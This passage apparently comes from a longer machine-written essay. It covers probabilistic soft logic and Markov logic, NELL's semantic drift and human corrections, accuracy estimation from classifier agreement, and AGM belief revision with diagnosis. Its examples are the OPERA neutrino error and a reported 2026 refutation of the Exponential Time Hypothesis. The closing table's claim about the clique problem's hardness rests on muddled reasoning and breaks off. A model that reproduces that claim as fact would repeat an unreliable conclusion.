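| PSL, most probable value with squared penalties and a prior | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The prior in the last row is a weak rule, with a weight of 0.1, that each unchecked claim is false. Bach and colleagues recommend such priors because most possible facts are false. With squared penalties, the prior makes belief fade gradually along a chain of implications. With linear penalties, the change is abrupt, and an anchor fact gives every claim in a chain of 14 a value of 1 but every claim in a chain of 16 a value of 0. This is because the penalty for breaking the first rule is 1.5, while the penalty for keeping all 16 claims true is 1.6.

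Squared penalties also handle conflicts more sensibly. In an example from Bach and colleagues, separate pieces of evidence suggest values of at least 0.9 and 0.6 for two claims that exclude each other, so their sum can't exceed 1. The total linear penalty is the same for any split that gives the stronger claim between 0.4 and 0.9, but the total squared penalty is lowest only at 0.65 and 0.35. The suggested values exceed the limit by 0.5, and this split subtracts half of the excess from each claim, just as least squares divides a misclosure equally among equally reliable measurements.

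However, truth values between 0 and 1 can hide a contradiction. Suppose A, B and C must each have the opposite value to the other two, which is impossible for true-or-false claims. In PSL, setting all three to 0.5 satisfies every relation. Fixing A at 1 as an anchor fact exposes the contradiction. If each relation has a linear penalty with a weight of 1, the total penalty is then at least 1. Intermediate values can also stop an inference. If two claims are both at 0.5, "x and y" has a value of 0, so a rule that requires both has no effect on its conclusion.

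### The cost of inference

Adding up the scores of all the worlds is possible only in tiny networks, because n unknown claims have 2ⁿ worlds. Exact inference in Markov logic is *#P-complete*, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of an NP-complete problem. Richardson and Domingos therefore used *Gibbs sampling*, which starts from one world and repeatedly picks a claim and redraws its value, using the probabilities implied by the current values of the claims that share a ground rule with it. The share of samples in which a claim is true estimates its probability. Inference in the university test took between 1.6 and 24.4 minutes for each research area when all the other facts were known. The researchers estimated that learning the weights in the most principled way would have taken 20 to 400 days because it required so much sampling, whereas their shortcut took less than 20 minutes.

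More recent methods try to avoid treating every object separately. *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* (2026) explains that inference in Markov logic can be restated as counting weighted worlds, and some algorithms do this for groups of interchangeable objects at once. But *Lifted Relational Probabilistic Inference via Implicit Learning* (2026) still describes grounding and learning the rules as bottlenecks for Markov logic and its neural successors.

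Finding the best assignment in PSL is a convex problem, like minimising the nuclear norm of a matrix. Bach and colleagues' algorithm splits the problem up by giving each ground rule its own copy of the values it mentions. It adjusts each copy to reduce that rule's penalty without moving far from the shared values, then averages the copies to update the shared values. It repeats both steps until the copies agree. On simulated social networks with up to 397,000 penalties and constraints, the algorithm took about 70 seconds, and the time grew in proportion to the size of the problem. A commercial solver needed 37 minutes for the largest network with linear penalties.

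In the researchers' tests, PSL was faster than Markov logic networks without being less accurate. One test used 2,708 scientific papers in seven subject categories. The rules said that a paper and the papers it cites tend to belong to the same category, and half the papers in each test set had known categories. PSL classified up to 81.8% of the others correctly in less than a second, while the best Markov logic network classified 79.7% correctly in three minutes. The times are not quite comparable, because the Markov logic network estimated probabilities by sampling while PSL looked for a single best assignment.

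Another test used trust ratings from Epinions, the review site where Guha and colleagues had studied distrust. The rules included "the enemy of my enemy is my friend", and the program learned a weight for each. For identifying distrust, PSL had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.48 and Markov logic 0.44, a difference that was not statistically significant. EigenTrust scored only 0.13 in a similar test. Logical rules can represent distrust directly, unlike EigenTrust's scores.

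### Cleaning a graph of extracted facts

Software that extracts facts from text makes many mistakes, and checking each fact by hand is impractical. In *Knowledge Graph Identification*, Pujara, Miao and colleagues (2013) used PSL to clean up such facts with an *ontology*, a set of general rules about categories and relations. Their main data came from NELL, a system that extracts facts from webpages.

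NELL had labelled Kyrgyzstan both a country and a bird. It had also extracted, with high confidence, the fact that the Kyrgyz Republic has a capital, Bishkek. In the ontology, only countries have capitals, so the Kyrgyz Republic must be a country. Another rule transfers labels between names that probably refer to the same thing, which makes Kyrgyzstan a country too. Under a third rule, nothing can be both a country and a bird. The model took the extracted facts as soft evidence, using NELL's confidence in each fact as its truth value.

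The researchers first tested the method on data from MusicBrainz, a public database of recordings, after removing or falsifying about a quarter of the labels and of certain relations. They gave the true facts higher confidence on average than the false ones. They set the weights by hand to 1 for extracted facts, 25 for rules about matching names and 100 for the ontology. In the table, *precision* is the share of accepted facts that were correct, and *recall* is the share of correct facts that the method accepted.

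| Method | Area under curve | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores alone | 0.672 | 0.946 | 0.477 |
| With matching names | 0.797 | 0.953 | 0.558 |
| With the ontology | 0.753 | 0.964 | 0.605 |
| With both | 0.901 | 0.970 | 0.714 |

This test was favourable because the researchers had introduced the errors at random, so correct neighbouring facts could usually outweigh them. But errors in real extractions often share a cause, such as a misleading phrase that appears on many pages.

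The gains were much smaller on NELL's data, which contained about 1.2 million candidate labels and 100,000 candidate relations. The researchers learned the weights from labelled facts and measured accuracy on a separate set judged by hand. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Method | Area under curve | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores alone | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.881 | 0.828 |
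| NELL's own selection | 0.765 | 0.801 | 0.580 | 0.673 |
| Earlier Markov logic model | 0.899 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| PSL | 0.904 | 0.777 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| PSL without the ontology | 0.887 | 0.813 | 0.839 | 0.826 |
| PSL on the complete graph | 0.718 | 0.709 | 0.929 | 0.804 |

PSL improved on the confidence scores only in recall. It recovered correct facts that the extraction software had given low confidence, but the facts it accepted were no more likely to be correct than those accepted using the confidence scores alone. The Markov logic model was better than PSL at excluding errors, but it took between a few minutes and an hour, compared with ten seconds for PSL.

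The Markov logic scores and the first two rows of PSL scores also come from an easier problem than cleaning the whole graph. Those tests limited inference to claims close to those in the test set, and the selection procedure left out many claims that would have contradicted the test claims. When Pujara and colleagues used PSL to infer the complete graph, it produced 4.9 million facts in 130 minutes but did worse than the confidence scores alone on every measure except recall.

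### Learned weights and wrong rules

Pujara and colleagues suspect that the cause was the weights, which they had learned in the restricted setting. During learning, the weight of the rule that certain labels exclude each other had fallen sharply, perhaps because the training data contained few contradictions for the rule to resolve. The complete graph contained many, and the rule was too weak to resolve them. Learned weights are therefore reliable only to the extent that the training problem resembles the real one. An expert who sets weights by hand may overestimate a rule or forget how it interacts with others, as in the A–B–C example.

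*Large-Scale Knowledge Graph Identification using PSL* (2013), a companion paper by the same researchers on a later version of NELL's data, treats the ontology as hard constraints. Of the 1% of facts with the highest truth values, 96% were correct, compared with 90% of the top 10% and 74% of the top quarter. The top of the ranking can therefore supply fairly reliable new facts even when the graph as a whole is unreliable. The model holds background facts fixed when they are certain, but treats facts that NELL had accepted in earlier rounds only as weighted hints. Holding those fixed as well would have turned NELL's old mistakes into anchor facts.

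A wrong rule with a high weight can do more damage than a wrong fact, because grounding repeats it for everything it applies to. One of Pujara and colleagues' example rules is that nothing is both a city and a country, but Singapore is both. Suppose the software correctly labels it a country with confidence 0.95 and a city with confidence 0.90. With squared penalties and the weights from the MusicBrainz test, the rule lowers these values to about 0.53 and 0.48, so a cut-off of 0.5 would discard the correct fact that Singapore is a city. The lower value for "city" then counts against other correct facts, such as any that name Singapore as a capital. The same would happen with Monaco and Vatican City.

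In Markov logic, weights add up, so one bad rule can outweigh several good ones. If three correct rules with weights of 1.5 support B and a mistaken rule with a weight of 5 opposes it, the probability of B is 0.38. An anchor fact that B is true would override the mistaken rule there, but the rule would still give wrong answers wherever nobody had checked. Several such overrides of the same rule are a good reason to lower its weight.

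Repeated evidence can have the same effect as giving a rule too much weight. A rule that "if a page states a claim, the claim is true" adds its full weight for every page, as if the pages were independent, and neither language can detect copying. Bach and colleagues describe a similar problem in which people with more friends receive more ground rules about their friends' interests. As a partial remedy, they replace the separate rules with a single rule about the friends' average interest.

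### Rules from language models

Writing rules by hand takes expertise, and four volunteers produced only 96 for one department. Language models can propose facts and rules much faster. Tarau (2025), in *On LLM-generated Logic Programs and their Inference Execution Methods*, extracts both from language models as logic programs, including if-then rules called Horn clauses. These programs can also accept a fact that is similar but not identical to text a model has generated. This makes them less sensitive to wording, but a near match may be a different claim.

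*Structure-Internalized Rule Language Model for Faithful Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) restricts which rules the model can propose. For each question, the system scores the relations in an existing knowledge graph and selects the most relevant ones to guide the model. The model then builds a rule one relation at a time, using only relations from the graph. A program can therefore always run the rule on the graph's facts and show which facts support the answer. A rule built this way can still be false, as the rule about cities and countries is.

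Neither approach gives its rules the kind of weights that Markov logic and PSL use, but *RLIE* (2025) comes closer. A language model writes rules in ordinary English, and *logistic regression*, a standard statistical method, learns a weight for each rule. The paper compares four ways of producing an answer. The regression can answer alone, or a language model can answer after reading the rules, the rules and their weights, or the rules, their weights and the regression's prediction.

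Logistic regression is a special case of the networks behind Markov logic. Each of its rules bears directly on one final answer, and no rule's conclusion is another rule's premise, so adding a rule can't lower belief in an intermediate claim the way it did with B. But this also means that logistic regression can't propagate a verified fact through a chain of unchecked claims. Its weights come from labelled examples, so a rule that the language model got wrong can lose its influence if enough of those examples contradict it.

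## A web-reading system that learned from seed facts

Pujara and colleagues cleaned up facts collected by NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started in January 2010. NELL began with a few seed facts about each subject and used the facts it accepted to learn how to find more. Accepting a false fact could therefore also make its methods for finding new facts less reliable.

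### From seeds to new facts

*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes the first version of NELL. The researchers defined 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport. They gave NELL 10 to 15 seed examples of each, and five starting text patterns for each category. Four programs, called *extractors*, then searched for more examples using different kinds of evidence.

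| Extractor | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | Words around a phrase | "Cup of aromatic X" suggests that X is a beverage |
| Lists and tables | Layout of webpages | A list with several known birds probably contains others |
| Word forms | Words, capitals and endings within a phrase | A phrase ending in "peak" is probably a mountain |
| Inference rules | Facts NELL already holds | An athlete in the NBA probably plays basketball |

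The pattern extractor searched 2 billion sentences for wording that often appears around known members of a category. If c accepted patterns supported a new candidate, the extractor gave it a probability of 1 − 0.5ᶜ. NELL promoted a candidate to a *belief* if one extractor gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several extractors proposed it with lower probabilities. Three patterns give 0.875 and four give 0.94, so four patterns were enough without another extractor. The formula treats the patterns as independent evidence, although the extractor had learned them all from the same set of beliefs.

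After each round of promotions, the extractors retrained on the larger set of beliefs and searched again. This version of NELL never removed a promoted belief.

### How browser cookies became baked goods

In *semantic drift*, one wrong promotion teaches an extractor a bad pattern, the pattern brings in more wrong facts, and those facts support further bad patterns. NELL's category of baked goods drifted because a cookie can also be a small file that a website stores in a browser. Carlson and colleagues trace one of the errors:

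1. NELL correctly believed that cookies were baked goods.
2. Because "cookies" also appears before the words "are enabled in", the pattern extractor learned "X are enabled in" as a sign of a baked good.
3. It found "persistent cookies" in the same position and proposed it as a baked good.
4. The word-form extractor gave a high probability to any phrase ending in "cookies", so it supported the proposal.
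5. NELL promoted "persistent cookies" to a belief.

The belief that started this sequence was true. The error came from treating two meanings of a word as one.

A New York Times article, quoted in Moral Machines' *Machine Learning Project at Carnegie Mellon* (2010), describes how the drift then spread beyond the word "cookies". NELL had accepted "Internet cookies" as a baked good and read the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies". When it read "I deleted my files", it inferred that files were probably baked goods too. Tom Mitchell, who led the project, called the result an "avalanche of mistakes".

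### Constraints that slow the drift

NELL's designers tried to limit drift by training the extractors together, under constraints that linked what they learned. This is called *coupled training*.

One constraint was mutual exclusion. NELL would not promote a phrase to a category if the phrase already belonged to another category that could not share members with it. Members of one category also served as negative examples for the other, which helped the extractors discard patterns that were too general. NELL also checked types, so it accepted that an organisation had offices in a place only if the two names were at least candidates for "organisation" and "location". It also gave weight to agreement between extractors, which is strong evidence only if their errors are independent.

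Agreement between the two extractors did not stop NELL from promoting "persistent cookies" as a baked good, because both had learned from the same belief about cookies and made the same mistake. Mutual exclusion could have prevented the error only if NELL had already put the phrase in a category that excluded baked goods. The order of promotions also matters. If NELL had first promoted "kingfisher" as a fish, mutual exclusion would have prevented it from later promoting the word as a bird.

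The rule extractor found an average of 66.5 new inference rules each time it ran, and human reviewers approved 92% of them within a few minutes. One rejected rule implied that blogs in the media sector were New York newspapers.

### Falling precision over 67 days

In 67 days, NELL completed 66 rounds and promoted 242,453 beliefs. To estimate precision, Carlson and colleagues drew 100 random beliefs from each third of the run. Several judges assessed them and discussed any disagreements. They counted facts that had once been true, such as the name of a team's former coach, as correct.

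| Rounds | Beliefs promoted | Estimated precision | Implied number of wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

The overall estimate was 74%. Each sample had only 100 beliefs, so the last figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, but the fall from 90% is much too large to be chance. Carlson and colleagues say the fall happened because NELL found the easiest facts first and because its mistakes led it to make more.

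Results from seven randomly chosen categories suggest that a few bad categories could account for much of the decline. The judges assessed 25 beliefs per category from each third of the run. In the last third, six of the seven categories still had a precision of at least 80%. Precision for the seventh, card games, fell from 40% to 20% and then to zero, as spam from casino websites led NELL to promote phrases such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list".

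Card games also accounted for 2,472 of the 6,527 beliefs that NELL added to these categories in the last third. When each category is weighted by its number of new beliefs, precision across all seven fell from 92% to 58%, close to the overall decline. Without card games, it fell only from 95% to 94%. The number of real card games is limited, but a category that accepts spam can keep growing almost indefinitely.

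Type checks failed where the types were too broad. The relation between a product and its type had a precision of 20% in the last third, with errors such as giving "PC" as Microsoft Office's product type. The ontology required only that the second name be an "item", which excluded very little.

### Seven more years of reading

The researchers began regularly correcting NELL's beliefs in June 2010, after noticing that about a quarter of its categories and relations were much less accurate than the rest. They scanned each one for about five minutes every two weeks. Mitchell corrected the error about Internet cookies and restarted NELL's learning about baked goods.

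*Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) describes NELL up to July 2017. By then the system held about 117 million beliefs, but only 3.81 million, or about 3%, with high confidence. It had 293 categories and 461 relations, and could now delete beliefs and treat most constraints as soft. When a belief changed, NELL spent that round updating only the beliefs directly linked to it, so a correction could take many rounds to reach its more distant consequences.

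To test whether NELL was getting better at reading, the researchers retrained its extractors on each of 12 dated versions of its knowledge base and used them to propose new facts. They judged about 11,000 of these proposals by hand. This is a fairer test of learning than the 2010 samples, because most versions used the same web text, so the facts were similarly difficult to extract. Mean average precision, which is 1 when every correct proposal ranks above every wrong one, rose over the years but stayed below about 0.6.

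Some of that improvement may be due to human help. People made 85,088 corrections in NELL's first 802 rounds, nearly all marking a belief as wrong. Project members made most of the corrections during the first two years, and visitors to NELL's website and its Twitter followers made most of them after that. NELL had about a dozen seed facts for each category and relation, or roughly 9,000 in total, so it received about nine corrections for every seed.

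Accuracy still varied widely by category. Among NELL's 1,000 most confident proposals for each category, more than 95% were correct for rivers and body parts, but well under half for several others.

- **Machine learning authors.** Many of the errors were computer scientists in other fields. NELL had no category for those fields that could have supplied negative examples.
- **Capital cities.** Fewer than half of the proposed pairs of capital and country were correct. The world has only about 200 capitals, so a list of 1,000 was bound to contain many errors unless it repeated the same cities under different names.
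- **Planets.** NELL had the same problem here, and kept searching after it had run out of real planets. It proposed "counter earth" and "asteroid ida".
- **Positions in sports teams.** NELL came to believe that phrases ending in "layer" were usually positions, and accepted "cloud layer". It had no easy way to discover the mistake.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If NELL could estimate how often each extractor was wrong, it could direct human help to where it was most needed. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) shows that agreement between *classifiers*, programs that decide whether a phrase belongs to a category, can provide such estimates without labelled examples.

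Two classifiers that answer yes or no agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂ and their errors are independent, the share of answers on which they agree, a₁₂, satisfies

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

Three classifiers give three such equations, which can be solved for each error rate:

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

For example, suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of phrases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so 1 − 2e₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the first classifier is wrong either 10% or 90% of the time. We can't tell which from agreement alone, just as we couldn't tell the six claims from their reversal using relations alone. The method therefore assumes that every classifier does better than chance, which gives error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%.

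Independence is a more doubtful assumption. If three classifiers are each wrong 20% of the time, but half of those errors come from a cause that makes all three wrong at once, the formula gives error rates of about 10%. In NELL's data, pairs of classifiers erred together roughly nine times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell therefore developed a second method, which also estimates how often classifiers err together. Many solutions fit the observed agreement, so the method chooses the one in which the classifiers' errors are closest to independent. They tested both methods on 15 NELL categories, using about 20,000 labelled phrases per category to measure the true error rates. Estimates that assumed independence were off by 2.82 percentage points. The second method, with a fourth classifier added, was off by 0.49 points and ranked the classifiers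 correctly in every category. On a harder task, matching brain scans to passages of a story, it was off by 4.36 points with eight classifiers and 10.97 with four.

A later paper by Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, adds logical constraints. If a phrase names a fish, any classifier that labels it a bird is wrong, and so is any that labels it not an animal. The true categories are unknown, so the method uses probabilistic soft logic to estimate them together with the error rates. The constraints can also help rule out the reversed solution. When seven categories exclude one another, a phrase belongs to at most one of them, but reversing every answer would put it in at least six.

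The table shows how far the estimates were from the measured error rates, in percentage points.

| Task | Majority vote | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven mutually exclusive categories | 23.8 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| Larger set, with some categories inside others | 30.3 | 29.1 | 18.0 |
| Fifteen categories, without constraints | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Both papers call these figures means but define them as sums over the classifiers. If the first two rows are sums, the new method was off by about 2.5 and 3 points for each of six classifiers, which fits the 2017 paper's claim that its estimates were within a few percent. If they are means, the estimates were poor. When the 2017 paper repeated the experiment on the fifteen categories, the 2014 method was off by 2.60 points, not 0.49, which raises a question about the earlier work.

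By 2018, Mitchell and colleagues had not built such self-evaluation into NELL. They also warn that a learning system can observe only whether its beliefs are consistent, and they leave open when an increase in consistency guarantees an increase in accuracy. For instance, the two extractors agreed on "persistent cookies", and this would have counted in favour of both even though both were wrong. The 2017 method can also use labelled examples, so a person could have exposed the error by labelling the phrase correctly.

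## Whether the verified fact or the inferred relation should give way

A correct label for "persistent cookies" would have shown that NELL had made a mistake, but not whether to blame a text pattern, a word ending or the original belief about cookies. The same difficulty arises whenever a verified fact contradicts a conclusion that rests on several premises. The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors illustrated it with a bird in a trap. Suppose somebody believes four things:

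- All European swans are white.
- The bird in the trap is a swan.
- The bird in the trap comes from Sweden.
- Sweden is part of Europe.

Together these four premises imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. Withdrawing any one or more of them removes the contradiction, which gives 15 options. Only the four options that withdraw a single premise withdraw no more than necessary. In each of those four, the remaining premises and the fact that the bird is black lead to a new conclusion.

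| Premise withdrawn | New conclusion |
|---|---|
| All European swans are white | Some European swans are not white |
| The bird is a swan | The bird belongs to another species |
| The bird comes from Sweden | The bird comes from somewhere else |
| Sweden is part of Europe | Sweden is outside Europe |

Logic alone can't determine which row is right, because all four are consistent. Most people would reject the last row, but only because they know where Sweden is. The observation could also be wrong, because the bird might be a white swan covered in oil. In the example with six true-or-false claims, known error rates could settle the conflict between the checks of A and F. Philosophers and computer scientists have looked for rules that work even when those rates are unknown.

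### Expansion, contraction and revision

The dominant theory of belief change, known as AGM, dates from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's 1985 paper *On the logic of theory change*. It represents a person's beliefs as a *belief set*, K, which contains every logical consequence of its own members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three ways to change K. *Expansion*, K + p, adds a statement p and everything that then follows, and removes nothing. *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes enough for K to stop implying p. *Revision*, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

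Expansion is enough if the new statement fits the old beliefs. If it doesn't, expansion produces a contradiction, from which every statement follows in classical logic. Revision therefore takes two steps, which the *Levi identity* combines:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

Someone who believes that a bird is white and learns that it is not must first give up the old belief, and can then add the new fact. The difficult choice is which beliefs to give up in the first step, called contraction.

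An AGM contraction starts from the *remainders*, the largest subsets of K that do not imply the unwanted statement. For the four premises alone, the remainders are the four sets of three premises. A *selection function* picks the best remainders, and the contraction keeps only what they have in common. If it picks just the set without "the bird comes from Sweden", only that premise is lost. If that set ties for best with the one without "the bird is a swan", both premises are lost. If all four sets tie, all the premises are lost.

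AGM also sets out postulates that any reasonable revision should satisfy. For example, the result should be consistent if the new statement is, and a new statement that contradicts none of the old beliefs should simply be added to them. The *success postulate* requires the revised set to contain the new statement. But the postulates also allow a revision that discards every old belief whenever the new statement contradicts any of them, so somebody who saw the black bird would also stop believing that Paris is the capital of France.

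Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by *epistemic entrenchment*, which is how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. A law of nature explains more than a single fact does, so people should generally keep the law. The ranking has to respect logic, so if p implies q, then p can't be more entrenched than q, and "p and q" is as entrenched as the less entrenched of the two. When a person stops believing p, they keep another belief q only if "p or q" is more entrenched than p.

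Suppose the bird's origin is the least entrenched of the four premises, and "the bird is white" is no more entrenched than the origin. "The bird is white or all European swans are white" is at least as entrenched as the general claim about swans, which makes it more entrenched than "the bird is white", so we keep the general claim. We keep two of the other premises for the same reason and give up the belief about the bird's origin. Together with the observation, the remaining premises then imply that the bird does not come from Sweden.

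However, a useful belief can be false. Europeans had long believed that all swans were white when Dutch sailors found black ones in Australia in 1697. If they had strictly preferred general laws to observations, they would have concluded that the birds were not swans.

### What somebody believed independently

A belief set does not distinguish between what a person has checked and what follows from it. Anyone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is also committed to "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", but has no separate reason to believe it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed an alternative, the *belief base*, which contains only beliefs a person holds independently. Consequences that no longer follow from the base disappear automatically.

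In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Abe had two anchor facts, while Bob had one anchor fact and a "same" relation, so correcting that fact reversed his belief about Ms Smith.

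Belief bases also avoid a problem with sources that turn out to be unreliable. Suppose a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source later says that she did have a child, AGM's *recovery* postulate requires the reader to believe again in both the son and the daughter. The belief set also contained "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which followed from the claim about the son. The reader could stop believing that she had a child without giving up this conditional, although it too came only from the novel. In a belief base containing only the claims about the son and the daughter, removing both also removes the conditional, so the reliable source restores only the belief that she had a child.

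### When to reject the new fact

The success postulate always gives priority to new information. If one witness says that the bird is black and an equally good witness then says that it is white, someone who follows AGM ends up believing the second. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed a postulate for repeated revisions under which the result is the same as if the first witness had never spoken. But the order in which reports arrive is usually no evidence of which is right.

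*Non-prioritized revision* drops the success postulate. Researchers have proposed several versions.

| Method | Rule | Result for the black bird |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-revision | Add the new statement, then restore consistency by removing either it or older beliefs | Depends on which of the five statements has the least value |
| Screened revision | Reject a statement that contradicts a protected core of beliefs | Rejected only if the core implies that the bird is white |
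| Credibility-limited revision | Accept only statements on a list of credible ones | Rejected if "the bird is black" is not on the list |
| Selective revision | Accept part of what the statement says | A report of "a black swan" might become "a black bird" |

Semi-revision needs a belief base because all contradictory belief sets are identical. Each contains every statement, so it no longer shows which beliefs were there before. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, describes combining belief bases with non-prioritized revision as a significant step towards methods that programmers can use.

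Screened revision resembles a surveyor's outlier test, which can lead the surveyor to reject a new measurement. But the test uses estimated error rates, whereas screened revision treats its core as certain. If a false belief gets into the core, no observation can remove it. Under the success postulate, by contrast, a single bad observation can displace a well-supported belief.

### Tracing a contradiction to its sources

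A program must record why it accepted each belief in order to withdraw only those that a correction affects. Jon Doyle's *truth maintenance system* of 1979 stores one or more justifications for every belief. When a premise is removed, the program follows these records and withdraws any belief that has no justification left. When it finds a contradiction, it traces the justifications back to the assumptions behind them and withdraws one of them.

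Doyle's system works with one set of assumptions at a time. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version labels each conclusion with every minimal set of assumptions that would support it. It also records each set that leads to a contradiction, so it can exclude any label containing that set. The program can then compare the four ways of explaining the black bird without restarting its reasoning for each.

Raymond Reiter used the same idea in 1987 to diagnose faulty machines. A *conflict set* is a group of components that can't all be working, given the observations. At least one component in every conflict set must therefore be faulty. A *diagnosis* is a minimal hitting set for the conflict sets, just as Sudoku clues have to hit every unavoidable set. Hansson's *kernel contraction* likewise removes at least one belief from each minimal set that implies the unwanted statement.

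The method works for claims as well as machines. Suppose we check two of the six claims and find A true and F false. These two checks and the five relations form a conflict set of seven items. Now suppose a third check finds C false. This agrees with the check of A but conflicts with the check of F through the relations C–D, D–E and E–F, which creates a second conflict set.

| Conflict set | Checks | Relations |
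|---|---|---|
| First | A, F | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–F |
| Second | C, F | C–D, D–E, E–F |

Only the check of F and the relations C–D, D–E and E–F are in both sets. Any other diagnosis needs two errors, one in the check of C and one in the check of A, A–B or B–C. Checking E would narrow the search further. If E is true, a single error that explains everything must be in E–F or the check of F. If E is false, it must be in C–D or D–E.

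Reiter's diagnoses do not include the probability of each error. Suppose one relation in ten is wrong, one check in a hundred is wrong, and errors are independent. Before anyone checks E, the probability that the check of F is wrong is then about 3%, compared with about 32% for each of the three relations. A relation should usually give way here, but only because the checks are more reliable. Preferring diagnoses with few errors can also mislead if one cause has produced several errors. Finding the smallest hitting set is also NP-hard.

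### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011, physicists reported that neutrinos, particles with very little mass, had apparently travelled faster than light, which should be impossible according to the theory of relativity. The neutrinos went from CERN, near Geneva, to the OPERA detector at Gran Sasso in Italy. They seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have, a difference about six times the stated uncertainty.

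The measurement depended on the distance, the clocks at both ends, the satellite link that synchronised them and the delays in the cables. All of these belonged to the same conflict set as relativity. The distance was an unlikely source of the conflict, because the researchers had measured the 730 km to within 20 cm, and light crosses 20 cm in less than a nanosecond.

Independent evidence also supported the speed limit. Neutrinos from a supernova observed in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, while the OPERA result implied a difference of about 25 parts in a million. However, the supernova neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so the 1987 observation could not rule out an effect that appeared only at high energies. The result from MINOS, an earlier experiment over a similar distance, was uncertain enough to fit either conclusion.

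Late in 2011 the OPERA team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses, and the neutrinos again seemed to arrive early. This made it less likely that the result came from an error in analysing the long pulses, but both measurements used the same timing equipment. The team then found a loose fibre-optic connection that had made the neutrinos seem to arrive roughly 70 nanoseconds too early. A clock running slightly fast had offset part of this error.

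The final version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) corrects for these faults and gives a difference of 6.5 nanoseconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 and a systematic uncertainty of about 8. This result is consistent with the speed of light, and the test with short pulses agreed after the corrections. A later paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012), describes a two-week run in May 2012 with better timing equipment. That run found a difference of 0.6 nanoseconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.4 and a systematic uncertainty of 3.0.

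A rough calculation shows why many physicists doubted the measurement before anyone had found a fault. Suppose the chance that neutrinos travel faster than light by this much is one in a million, and the chance that a complicated timing system has an undiscovered fault of this size is one in a hundred. If the early arrival is equally likely in both cases, a fault is 10,000 times more probable than faster-than-light neutrinos. The small stated uncertainty doesn't change this, because it covered only the sources of error the team knew about.

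These odds were a good reason to look for a fault, but they did not show there was one. If physicists had treated relativity as part of a protected core, they would have rejected the result without inspecting the equipment, even if the result had been right.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, the established belief about 3-SAT gave way. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of clauses, each with up to three statements, can all be true at once. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ assignments to try. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which holds that for some fixed c above zero, every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps. A stronger version, SETH, concerns longer clauses. Nobody had proved either hypothesis, but researchers had used them as premises in hundreds of proofs that other problems are hard.

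Lance Fortnow explains the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity published two days after OpenAI announced the result. OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2 to the power of n log log n/√(log n) steps, ignoring constants in the exponent. For large enough n, this exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n, so ETH is false. SETH is also false because it implies ETH.

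The new result had much better support than the old belief. OpenAI published a proof checked by computer in the language Lean, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, also formalised in Lean. Researchers soon posted simpler proofs. A proof checker doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means, but Szeider did so in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found the Lean statement correct, though its bound is slightly weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper. The evidence for ETH was mainly that many people had looked for a faster algorithm without finding one. Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-author on the blog, listed this among the reasons for believing such hypotheses in notes he wrote about two years before the refutation and published after it, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He also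 noted that it was not mathematical evidence.

### What happened to the results that depended on it

A theorem of the form "if ETH is true, then this problem is hard" is still a theorem. But now that ETH is known to be false, the theorem gives no reason to think the problem is either hard or easy. As Fortnow points out, the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true. The status of each hardness result therefore depends on its other relations.

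| Earlier claim | Other relations | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether n points contain a clique of a given size takes time exponential in n | The problem can be translated efficiently into 3-SAT | False |
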